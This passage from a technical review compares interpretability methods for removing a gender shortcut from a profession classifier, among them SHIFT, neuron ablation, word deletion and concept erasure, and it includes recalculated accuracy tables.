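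Features with a large effect on this task were also easier to understand than most, which made the second step much easier. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable features were, from 0 to 100. The thirty features with the largest effects on the biography classifier averaged 81.5, while randomly chosen features averaged 52.8.

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant. They present SHIFT as working even when nobody knows the unintended signal in advance, but they had built the test around gender, so they knew what to look for. That knowledge can hardly have affected how they judged a feature that detects "she", but it might have affected how they judged borderline features, such as one for caring. The experiment doesn't show how someone without that knowledge would have sorted the borderline features.

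The third step does not change Pythia's weights. Each time the repaired classifier processes a biography, the SAEs compute the strengths of the 55 features and subtract those features' contributions from the activations. Anyone using the repaired classifier therefore has to run the SAEs too.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* is named after graphs whose nodes are features and whose edges are estimates of how much one feature acts through another. Marks and colleagues computed such a graph for the biography classifier, but SHIFT used only the list of nodes, and Marks has said that the edges played no role in the experiment. He hopes that a feature's place in the graph will help people interpret it. It might, but the scores below are not evidence for that.

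Other ways of choosing features may work as well as SHIFT's. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the biography test on three language models with its own method, CircuitLasso, and reports profession accuracy comparable to SHIFT's, with fewer features and much less computing time, particularly for large models. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), by Shan and SHIFT co-author Mueller, compares features chosen by their estimated effect on the output with features chosen by correlation. In Gemma-2-9B, a much larger model than Pythia-70M, ablating features chosen by effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without harming the model's ability to recognize names. For bias about education, features chosen by correlation worked better. So ranking features by estimated effect, as SHIFT does in its first step, is a reasonable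 default but not the best choice for every kind of bias.

### Scores before and after retraining

The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published scores using the earlier equations. The familiar groups are male professors and female nurses, and the unfamiliar groups are female professors and male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Familiar groups | Unfamiliar groups |
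|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Zeroing the features raises the classifier's profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, and retraining adds another 4.6 points. Much of the effect comes from features that respond to single words, according to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*.

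Retraining on the ambiguous set helps, even though the classifier first learned to use gender from that set, because the gender features are now zero. Profession is then nearly the only thing left that predicts the labels, so "male professor" and "female nurse" effectively become labels for professor and nurse.

Retraining also repairs damage from the ablation. The original head learned its weights and offset from activations that contained the gender features. In the invented example, the pronoun feature contributed 4 points to the female nurse's score. Zeroing that feature lowers her score to −1, so the original head classifies her as a professor, even if her text mentions hospitals many times. Retraining can raise the offset and give more weight to mentions of hospitals. Logistic regression adjusts its weights mainly in response to examples that it gets wrong or is unsure about. Gender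 made nearly every training example easy to classify, so there was little pressure on the original head to learn about profession.

The group scores are consistent with a misplaced offset, which would produce uneven scores by favouring one profession over the other. By the same reasoning as for CBP, one of the two unfamiliar groups scored 76.0% before retraining and the other about 93%. Retraining raised the lower score to 89.0% and left the higher one at about 93%. The published scores don't show which group scored lower, so this explanation can't be checked further.

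The retrained classifier matches the oracle on profession accuracy, which is why Marks calls the final result as good as possible. But it is 2.9 points behind the oracle on the worst group. It also does four points better on the familiar groups than on the unfamiliar ones, while the oracle does slightly worse on the familiar groups. The classifier therefore still depends slightly on gender, which the average accuracy doesn't show.

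### How much the web text contributes

The earlier objection to SHIFT was that the Pile contains examples that separate gender from profession. Marks replied that one could interpret the features about as well using only the ambiguous biographies.

His reply concerns how a person reads the features, not how the SAE learned them, where the Pile may matter more. The penalty on total strength favors merging concepts that always occur together. Suppose that "about a woman" and "about nursing" are two directions at right angles, and that every activation containing one at strength 1 also contains the other at strength 1. Two separate features would have a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single feature halfway between the two directions would give the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. An SAE trained on such data would tend to learn the merged feature, and a person couldn't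 remove gender from it without also removing nursing.

An SAE trained only on the ambiguous biographies would probably still learn a feature for "she", because "she" and "nurse" are different tokens with different activations. The risk of merging gender and profession into one feature is greater in later layers, where the activation at a comma may carry both. Training the SAEs on the ambiguous biographies alone would show how much this matters.

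None of this breaks the rules of the hard version of the problem, which allows general unlabelled text, but it does limit what we can conclude from the result about harder tasks. Ordinary text contains millions of examples that separate gender from profession. It may contain far fewer that separate "true" from "seems true to the people who check", and then the SAE would have few examples to learn the difference from, and the person reading its features would have few examples to interpret them with.

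### SAEs specialized for biographies

A general SAE may have few features for the language of professional biographies. To improve on this, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, searched the Pile for text similar to five biographies from the dataset and continued training general SAEs for Pythia-70M on the eight million tokens they retrieved. At the same activation threshold, 908 features were active in the specialized SAEs and 602 in the general ones. Many of the additional features detect gendered names and pronouns, and others detect nursing or academia.

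They then ran SHIFT with both kinds of SAE, and repeated the experiment with dictionaries cut to an eighth of their size.

| SAEs | Features in each | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 32,768 | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut | 4,096 | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
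| Specialized, cut | 4,096 | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The specialized SAEs reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% before retraining, 12.5 points above the general SAEs, but the comparison isn't like for like. The scores for the full general SAEs are identical to those published by Marks and colleagues, who had a person judge the features. For the specialized SAEs, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the person with an automatic rule. They ranked features by their effect on gender accuracy in the labelled balanced set, tried removing between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set.

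A skyline is a comparison method that receives information denied to the tested method. Marks and colleagues had run a simpler skyline with their general SAEs, removing the 55 features with the most influence on gender accuracy. It reached 88.5% on profession but only 62.9% on the worst group, which is worse than the human judge. So labels alone don't explain the 12.5-point difference. Part of it might come from trying 200 different numbers of features, a search that Muhamed and colleagues don't report for the full general SAEs.

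The result is best read as a measure of the dictionary. It suggests that specialized SAEs separate gender from profession more cleanly if someone with labels picks the features. It is unclear whether a person without labels would pick equally well from a larger set of candidates. The gain may make little practical difference in this task, because after retraining the specialized SAEs lead by only half a point on the worst group.

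The two lower rows of the table measure how well SHIFT works when the dictionary lacks most of its features. Muhamed and colleagues kept only the first 4,096 features of each general SAE, which is an arbitrary eighth because the order of features in an SAE has no meaning. They intended this as a worst case, in which an SAE lacks features for concepts that matter to the task. For the specialized version, they cut the dictionary first and then trained it on the retrieved text, so the 4,096 features could adapt to biographies.

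The cut did a lot of damage with the general SAEs. Information that the missing features represented ends up in the error term ε, which SHIFT leaves in the network, so much of the gender information survives the ablation. Retraining then did little, with profession accuracy going from 80.5% to 80.0% and gender accuracy from 68.2% to 68.8%, because the surviving gender information still predicts the labels on the ambiguous set and the retrained head keeps using it. The specialized SAEs recovered nearly all of the lost performance with the same number of features, and retraining brought them to 93.2% on profession.

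## Neuron ablation, and the three methods side by side

SHIFT needs an SAE for every part of the network that feeds the classifier. Neuron ablation works directly on the coordinates of the activations, so it doesn't need SAEs. It ranks neurons by their influence on the classifier, selects the ones that carry the unintended signal, and replaces their values with constants.

### Ranking neurons

Marks and colleagues treat each coordinate of the output vectors of the attention blocks, the MLP blocks and each residual stream layer as a neuron. Pythia-70M has roughly 8,000 such neurons below the biography head, compared with 524,288 SAE features.

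They estimate each neuron's indirect effect as they do for features, but ablate a neuron by setting it to its mean instead of zero. A feature is zero on most tokens, so zeroing it returns it to its usual value. A neuron may never be close to zero. Suppose one averages 5.2 in biographies of women and 4.8 in biographies of men. Zeroing it would lower its activation by about 5 in every biography, to a value that the later layers have never received. Setting it to 5.0 everywhere removes the difference between men and women and changes little else.

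Older ways of selecting neurons start from a probe. A regularized probe is a linear probe whose training minimizes

(error on the labels) + λ₁(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) + λ₂(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The first penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the second spreads weight among neurons that carry the same information. Researchers then treat the neurons with the largest remaining weights as representing the concept. With a sparse probe, they fix the number of neurons in advance, for example at ten, and search for the ten that best predict the label. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) presents case studies that use this technique. AURA (Suau et al., 2024) scores each neuron by how well its value alone separates texts with a concept from texts without it.

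All of these methods need labels for the concept, which is a serious obstacle here. On the ambiguous set, a gender probe and a profession probe would train on identical labels and become the same probe. The methods also measure only correlation, and a neuron can track gender without influencing the classifier. Ranking by indirect effect solves the correlation problem, but it still needs labels.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

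Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The network represents "about a woman" by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "about nursing" by (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so a linear probe can read either concept without interference. But the first coordinate rises with both, so ablating it removes 36% of the gender direction's squared length and 64% of the nursing direction's. Ablating an SAE feature along (0.6, 0.8) could remove gender and leave nursing intact.

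Nothing in the residual stream discourages this arrangement, because the network adds vectors there without treating any coordinate specially. The problem is worse because Pythia-70M has only 512 coordinates at each point and presumably many more concepts to represent, so some concepts have to share coordinates.

Marks and colleagues tried to run SHIFT with neurons instead of features, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons. One was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any token in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. Another had positive values on tokens starting with a capital letter and negative values on many other tokens with no visible theme. The names of people, universities and hospitals all start with capital letters, so neither pattern shows whether the neuron contributes to gender or to profession.

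The interpretability ratings also differed little. On the 0–100 scale, the thirty neurons with the largest effects on the biography classifier averaged 36.0, and random neurons averaged 32.6. Choosing influential units rather than random ones raised the average rating by about 3 points for neurons, compared with 29 for features.

### The neuron skyline

Marks and colleagues then used the labelled balanced set, which SHIFT doesn't use, to find the 55 neurons that contribute most to gender accuracy, and mean-ablated them. This neuron skyline reached 75.5% profession accuracy, 73.2% gender accuracy and 41.5% on the worst group. That improves on the unrepaired classifier but is worse than CBP, which uses no gender labels.

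Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender are also useful for predicting profession. Judging by the scores, this seems to be only part of the explanation. By the earlier equations, the neuron skyline is 98.7% accurate on the familiar groups and 52.3% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. In the rough model applied earlier to CBP, the push toward the gender-matching profession falls from 1.57 to 1.08, and the push toward the right profession rises from 0.88 to 1.14.

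On this model, ablating the 55 neurons removed about a third of the reliance on gender and did not visibly harm profession prediction. SHIFT reduces the same reliance to 0.21. The 55 neurons probably hold too little of the gender information for ablating them to have a larger effect.

### How fair the comparison is

The number 55 comes from how many features a person flagged, and there is no reason to think it is the right number of neurons to ablate. Zeroing a feature can change all 512 coordinates, but only on tokens where the feature is active, while ablating a neuron changes one coordinate on every token. The 55 neurons are also spread over fifteen places in the network, an average of fewer than four per place. A larger set might have done better, but Marks and colleagues report no results for any other number.

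The choice of replacement value gives neuron ablation an advantage. In the layer that feeds the head, using the mean instead of zero only adds a constant to the score, which keeps the offset roughly correct. SHIFT sets its features to zero, so it needs retraining to correct the offset. Marks and colleagues don't describe any retraining for the neuron skyline, but retraining probably wouldn't have helped much, just as it did little for the general SAEs with most of their features removed.

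Ranking units one at a time can also miss important ones. If two neurons each carry enough gender information for a confident answer, ablating either alone changes little, and both rank low. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* avoids this by learning jointly which SAE features to keep, and reports smaller sets that explain the model's behavior better than those from earlier methods. Ranking features individually has the same problem, but it is probably worse for neurons if their information is spread more widely.

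### Counting neurons and features in a grammar task

Marks and colleagues also compared neurons and features on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They looked for a small set of units, called a circuit, that preserves this ability when they mean-ablate everything else. Let m be the model's average preference for the correct verb. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

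where "nothing" means that every unit is ablated. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 2, faithfulness is 0.5.

In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neuron nodes to explain half. In Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, the figures were about 500 and 50,000. A unit at two token positions counts as two nodes, so the same feature or neuron can be counted more than once.

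The feature circuits benefited from including SAE error terms, each of which is a whole vector (512 numbers in Pythia) but counts as a single node. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also tested circuits without error terms. Removing the error terms for the attention and MLP blocks did limited harm, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and capped the faithfulness that circuits could reach.

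The reverse test is stronger evidence for features. Ablating a few features eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error term left in place. The same result required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

### Better neurons, and a better way to rank them

Later work suggests that much of this gap came from the choice of neurons. An MLP block computes a long hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and mixes the results into its output. The nonlinear step encourages concepts to align with individual hidden coordinates. Marks and colleagues used the output coordinates, which are mixtures of the hidden ones.

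In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B using hidden neurons. The circuits were about a hundred times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than those built from SAE features. Ranking the neurons with a different method, RelP, removed this remaining difference. For each input, RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers, so it needs one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task. Hidden neurons also did well without matched pairs of sentences, which are not available for biographies.

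This shows that a few neurons can control a behavior, but SHIFT also needs a person to understand them. Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions written by a language model. Changing the strength of one of these 23 neurons switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of fifty similar questions. This is encouraging, but a SHIFT user would have to judge the other 234 neurons too. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

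Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well single units separate concepts, such as the four topics in AG News. For one unit, let p₁, …, pₖ be the distributions of its values on texts about each of k concepts, and let M be their average. The separability score is

√[(H(M) − average of H(pᵢ)) / log₂ k],

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On AG News, Gemma-2-2B's neurons averaged 0.366, and the features of two SAEs averaged 0.650 and 0.709. Features also scored higher on the other four datasets. The metric probably favors them somewhat, because it gives a score of 1 to any unit active for only one concept, and a rarely active feature can meet that condition by chance.

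The advantage of features over neurons depended on the kind of ablation. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept while preserving the others. When they weakened each value according to how strongly it indicated the target concept, features beat neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the selected units to zero, as SHIFT does, features won only 19 of 40. They selected units by high activation, without measuring the units' effects or asking a person to judge them, so this result doesn't predict how SHIFT would perform. It does show that units that separate concepts better are not necessarily better to set to zero.

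### The scores on Pythia-70M

| Classifier | Needs besides the ambiguous set | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | nothing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random features ablated | SAEs | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Neuron skyline | balanced set with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| CBP | twenty keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Feature skyline | SAEs, balanced set with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
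| SHIFT | SAEs, general text, a person's judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | the same as SHIFT | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle | balanced set with profession labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

All of these scores measure repair. Only SHIFT also gives a person a readable list of what the original classifier used.

The random ablation is a weak control because so few features are active at a typical token that 55 random features will usually include none of them. Removing a random 55 of the 67 influential features would have tested the person's judgement better.

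The feature skyline isn't a true upper bound, since it scores below SHIFT on the worst group. Its features are ranked for gender accuracy, not worst-group accuracy. The skyline and the person also each selected 55 features from the same 67 candidates, so the two selections must share at least 43. Similar scores are therefore only modest evidence that the person chose well.

The skyline's worst-group accuracy of 62.9% is doubtful. With four groups of equal size, its profession and gender accuracies imply averages of 92.8% on the familiar groups and 84.2% on the unfamiliar ones. If one group in either pair scored 62.9%, the other would have to score above 100%. If the profession and gender accuracies are right, the skyline's worst group scored at least 68.4%, and it may have done better or worse than SHIFT's 76.0%.

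### The same test on Gemma-2-2B

The version of the paper published in 2025 adds results for Gemma-2-2B, using existing public SAEs. Many layers worked equally well for the classifier on the ambiguous data, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to choose the layer where the unrepaired classifier generalized worst, which left the most room for improvement. They found 46 influential features with SHIFT and judged 43 of them irrelevant.

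The last two columns are again calculated from the published scores.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Familiar groups | Unfamiliar groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% | 99.6% | 35.8% |
| Random features ablated | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% | 99.6% | 35.0% |
| Neuron skyline | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% | 99.4% | 30.8% |
| CBP | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 90.1% |
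| Feature skyline | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% | 84.5% | 77.1% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% | 97.4% | 92.6% |
| Oracle | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% | 95.6% | 94.4% |

For retrained SHIFT, the worst group scores slightly above the calculated average for the unfamiliar groups, so the groups may not have been exactly equal in size.

Before retraining, CBP beats SHIFT by 14.2 points on profession and 36.7 on the worst group. After retraining, SHIFT leads by 4.8 and 6.2 points, respectively. The comparison after retraining is fairer because CBP also trains its probe on the inputs it will use.

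The damage before retraining again looks like a misplaced offset, but the gap between the two unfamiliar groups is much wider than on Pythia. One group scored 50.0%, so the other must have scored about 99%.

CBP is about equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar groups, so it shows almost no remaining reliance on gender. Retrained SHIFT is more accurate on both, but its accuracy is still nearly five points higher on the familiar groups than on the unfamiliar ones. SHIFT therefore has a modest advantage over twenty keywords on this model, and it requires SAEs and a person to judge 46 features.

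On Gemma, the neuron skyline does worse than no repair, with worst-group accuracy falling from 18.2% to 5.6%. Gemma has more layers than Pythia and more coordinates in its activations, so 43 neurons are an even smaller share of the total. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports experiments only on Pythia, but its main criticism concerns the dataset and would also apply to the Gemma scores.

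## Word deletion and other simple baselines on the biography task

Researchers who retested SHIFT argued on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that the biography task is too easy. They deleted a short list of gendered words from the biographies, trained a new probe without an SAE, and got about the same accuracy as SHIFT.

Two biographies from the dataset, which the retest prints in full, help show why this works. One, about a nurse, lists four nursing positions by title, uses "she" or "her" five times and mentions that she is a mother of two. The other, about an engineer, contains "Assistant Professor" twice. So the occupation still appears in both texts without their opening sentences.

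### Ten features at the embedding layer

Of the 55 features that SHIFT removed from Pythia-70M, ten belong to the SAE for word embeddings. A word's embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so each of this SAE's features is equally active on every "she". According to Marks and colleagues, only about three of the SAE's features are active on an average token. Zeroing a feature replaces a word's vector with a different fixed vector wherever the word occurs, which is close to editing the text.

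The retest compared zeroing these ten features, zeroing the other 45, and zeroing all 55 as in the original experiment:

| Features zeroed | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| 45 other features | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |

The ten embedding features alone achieve most of the repair. The 45 others come close on average accuracy but do much worse on the worst group. Since the four groups are equal in size, the other three must average about 90% with the ten embedding features and 92.5% with the 45 others. A misplaced offset could produce this pattern, and retraining might have removed much of the difference.

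Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already run a version of this experiment in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Their unrepaired classifier scored 59% on profession. Ablating gender features in the embedding SAE raised this to 86%, ablating them only in the later SAEs raised it to 84%, and doing both raised it to 88%. The separate gains are 27 and 25 points, but the combined gain is only 29, so the effects of the two ablations mostly overlap. We would expect this if the later features depend on the earlier ones, since a later feature that detects "she" has little to respond to once the embedding no longer marks the word as female.

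Embedding features are therefore sufficient for most of the repair, but they aren't necessary. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% with a single TopK SAE at the layer the head reads. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token instead of penalizing their total strength. Marks and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that don't cover the embeddings, and SHIFT still reached 95.0% after retraining.

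The runs without embedding features show that SHIFT can remove gender information at several depths of the network. They don't show that it can remove a signal that no single word carries, because a feature in a later layer can still be a simple detector of pronouns or names.

### Deleting the words

For the simplest baseline, the researchers deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained a linear probe on the ambiguous set, using Pythia's averaged activations as before. At layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero), the probe reached 93.7% profession accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group. Retrained SHIFT is the fair comparison because it also fits a new head to the ambiguous set, and it scored 93.1% and 89.0%.

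However, word deletion reached only 86.5% at layer 4, the layer the original classifier reads. That is 6.6 points below retrained SHIFT and two points below SHIFT without retraining. The claim that word deletion matches SHIFT therefore holds only if the layer can be chosen freely.

Someone with only the ambiguous set might not have chosen layer 1, since almost every example in that set is easy to classify and accuracy on it is little help in choosing a layer. If the researchers chose layer 1 for its accuracy on balanced data, their baseline benefited from labels that SHIFT didn't have. SHIFT might also do better at layer 1, but the retest doesn't include that run.

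The difference between layers may come from gendered words that the researchers did not delete, including first names and words such as "mother" and "husband". De-Arteaga and colleagues also deleted first names, and their classifiers could still guess gender about two times in three. Pythia's later layers may combine these scattered clues into a clearer representation of gender, which a probe trained on the ambiguous set would then use. If so, the result at layer 4 counts in SHIFT's favour, because SHIFT can zero a gender feature at whichever layer it appears. The probe's gender accuracy would help test this explanation, but the retest gives only profession scores.

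### A classifier that only counts words

The researchers also trained probes directly on the embeddings of a different language model. Averaging the embeddings turns a linear probe into a word counter. Let e(v) be the embedding of word v, and let n(v) be the number of times v occurs in a biography of T words. The probe's score is then

w · m + b = [sum over all words v of n(v) × (w · e(v))] / T + b.

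Each word contributes a fixed amount, w · e(v), every time it occurs. Word order makes no difference, so the probe gives the same score to "the nurse thanked the professor" and "the professor thanked the nurse".

With the gendered words deleted, such a probe trained on the ambiguous set reached 92.7% on balanced data. An oracle probe on the same embeddings, trained on correctly labelled balanced data without any deletion, reached 89%. The 3.7-point lead over the oracle comes from a run with a single random seed, so part of it may be luck. The 0.6-point difference between word deletion and retrained SHIFT is too small to rank the two methods. Probes on Pythia's own embeddings worked less well.

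The runs differ in model, layer and training, so only some of them are directly comparable:

| Method | Activations used | New probe or head? | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Pythia, layer 4 | no | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | Pythia, layer 4 | yes | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Word deletion | Pythia, layer 4 | yes | 86.5% | not reported |
| Word deletion | Pythia, layer 1 | yes | 93.7% | 89.2% |
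| Word deletion | another model's embeddings | yes | 92.7% | not reported |
| Oracle | another model's embeddings | yes | 89% | not reported |

The embedding probes are the best evidence that the task needs only word-level information. A classifier can reach about 93% without using any information about how the words in a biography relate to each other, so a high score on this task can't show that a method handles more complicated concepts. The researchers consider this a problem with the dataset, not evidence that SHIFT is a bad method, and they call for tests on distinctions that matter more for safety.

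### Working and being useful

One reply to the retest is that SHIFT works as intended, even though word deletion does about as well on this task. SHIFT's ablations might have left enough gender information in the activations for the retrained head to learn the same shortcut again, and the experiment showed that this didn't happen.

According to the reply, SHIFT may have worked here only because ablating pronoun features is nearly the same as deleting pronouns. In that case it could fail wherever word deletion fails, so it isn't enough to defend SHIFT by saying that word deletion would obviously fail on harder tasks and that there is no reason to expect the same of SHIFT. The successful runs without embedding features are, according to the reply, very weak evidence against this worry. That seems right, because later features can also detect single words. Only a comparison on another task could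 settle whether SHIFT works where word deletion fails.

### Could something simpler have revealed gender?

According to the same reply, SHIFT's one remaining advantage is that it can bring an unnoticed signal to a person's attention, whereas deleting gendered words requires already knowing that gender is the problem. This difference is real, but it matters only if easier ways of inspecting the data would miss the signal.

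One simple baseline is to train a word-count classifier on the ambiguous set and read the words with the largest weights. Another is to give a language model some biographies from each class and ask how the two groups differ. The retest includes neither method, and the original experiment does not use either as a baseline.

Word counts would almost certainly have revealed gender. The gender labels come from pronouns, so pronouns almost necessarily separate the male professors from the female nurses. Words about work are unlikely to separate them as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "she" appears in 95% of the nurses' biographies and 3% of the professors', while "hospital" appears in 50% and 5%. In a list of words ranked by the difference, "she" (92 points) would be far above "hospital" (45 points). Anyone who read the top of that list would notice the problem immediately. A language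 model, or a person who read ten biographies from each class, would probably detect it too.

But such a list describes only the data, so it would be the same whether the classifier relied on gender or ignored it. An investigator could identify which words a classifier uses by deleting one word at a time from the biographies and measuring how much the loss rises. This is the word-level version of SHIFT's first step, and it needs no SAE or additional labels.

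SAE features have an advantage when a signal is spread over many rare words. Each of the thousands of female first names may be too uncommon to rank high on its own, but a single feature that responds to many of them could rank high. This matters less in the biographies, because someone would already have seen from the pronouns that gender was a problem and could then use a standard list to delete names.

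Once someone suspects gender, editing the text can also help choose between two classifiers. Changing "he" to "she" throughout a male professor's biography makes it describe a female professor without changing the correct profession label. An investigator could run both classifiers on a few hundred such edits and keep the one that still predicts "professor". Marks's formal problem excludes labelled examples on which the classifiers disagree, but when the signal consists of replaceable words, anyone can make such examples from the ambiguous set. The restriction is more realistic for signals that nobody knows how to edit.

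### Concept erasure with labels

Another family of baselines changes the activations instead of the text. Concept erasure transforms activations so that a certain kind of probe, usually a linear one, can no longer predict a chosen concept from them. Erasing gender would give the classifier's head activations with no linearly readable gender information.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts by training a linear gender probe with weights w. It then removes the part of every activation that lies along w:

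m′ = m − (w · m) w / |w|².

Once INLP removes the first probe's direction, that probe gives everyone the same score. A new probe may still predict gender from another direction, so INLP trains one and removes its direction too, repeating until new probes do no better than chance. Each round removes one dimension, along with any other information it carried.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) presents R-LACE, which trains the projection and a gender probe against each other. On GloVe word vectors, from which a linear classifier could originally predict gender perfectly, removing one direction was enough to stop linear probes from recovering gender, while INLP had to remove more than one. Nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender with over 90% accuracy. That would matter little if the erasure took place right before the biography classifier's linear head, but it would matter more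 in an earlier layer, because the nonlinear layers that follow might restore the signal.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces this search with a formula. A linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for men and women. Let δ be the average for women minus the average for men, μ the average over everyone, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. For a concept with two values, the smallest edit that makes the averages equal is

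m′ = m − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(m − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction measures how far an activation lies toward the women's side, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ.

*LEACE* includes a test on activations from BERT, an older language model, for the same biographies, which are labeled by gender and profession. Gender probes fell to chance accuracy after a small edit to the activations. R-LACE came close to this result, but INLP did not. The experiment also measured, for each occupation, how much more often a profession classifier correctly identified the occupation for women than for men. The correlation between this gap and the share of women in the occupation fell from 0.867 before the edit to 0.392 after it.

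With labels, then, it is possible to remove much of the gender information while keeping most of the profession information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a further indication. Its method, LEOPARD, targets nonlinear gender information too, by matching the distributions of activations for men and women. These are its scores on the biographies at two settings of the projection's rank, the number of dimensions it keeps:

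| Dimensions kept | Components used to model each distribution | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 64.1% | 70.2% |
| 200 | 10 | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 | 10 | 54.0% | 54.2% |

Modelling the distributions in more detail lowers gender accuracy by 7.3 points and profession accuracy by only 1.7. Cutting the dimensions from 200 to 50 lowers gender accuracy by another 2.8 points but profession accuracy by 14.3. Most of the drop in profession accuracy therefore occurs when the dimensions are cut, and the correlation between gender and profession needn't be the cause.

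### Why erasure fails on the ambiguous set

Marks and colleagues list concept erasure among the methods that need labelled data in which the two signals, here gender and profession, do not always match. On the ambiguous set the two labels always match, so the average difference between women and men is also the average difference between nurses and professors. Erasing this difference removes everything a linear head could have learned about either label.

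For example, suppose a representation has two coordinates with the same amount of random variation in each. The first is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and the second is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor. On the ambiguous set, δ = (2, 2), and the LEACE formula subtracts half the sum of the coordinates from each coordinate.

| Biography | In the ambiguous set? | Before erasure | After erasure |
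|---|---|---|---|
| male professor | yes | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| female nurse | yes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| female professor | no | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| male nurse | no | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The two groups in the training data now have the same average activation, so a new head can't learn to separate them. The other two groups, female professors and male nurses, can still be told apart, but no training example shows which is which. Keeping the old head doesn't help either. If it weights gender more than profession, as the unrepaired classifier does, it will still tend to label female professors as nurses and male nurses as professors, and it will now do no better than chance on the two training groups.

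The missing labels could come from general text. Someone could collect passages about men and women, label them by their pronouns, compute δ from them and erase it from the biography activations. This would work best if the passages covered men and women in similar occupations, since otherwise δ would again contain some information about profession. Like word deletion, this method requires knowing in advance that the unwanted signal is gender.

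## Automated scores for removing an unwanted signal

SHIFT requires a person to read dozens of features for every classifier, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the SHIFT paper, turned the biography experiment into a score called spurious correlation removal (SCR), which a program can compute in seconds once it has the activations. They use SCR to grade SAEs, not classifiers.

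### Spurious correlation removal

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on an ambiguous set, such as male professors and female nurses. This is the classifier that needs repair.
2. Train another probe to predict the unintended signal, here gender.
3. Rank the SAE's features by how much they contribute to the gender probe, and zero the top N in the classifier's input.
4. Measure the classifier's profession accuracy on the balanced set, without retraining it.

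The ranking in step 3 uses a quantity called attribution. If the gender probe has weights w, and feature i has direction dᵢ, then

attribution of i = (dᵢ · w) × (average strength of i for women − average strength of i for men).

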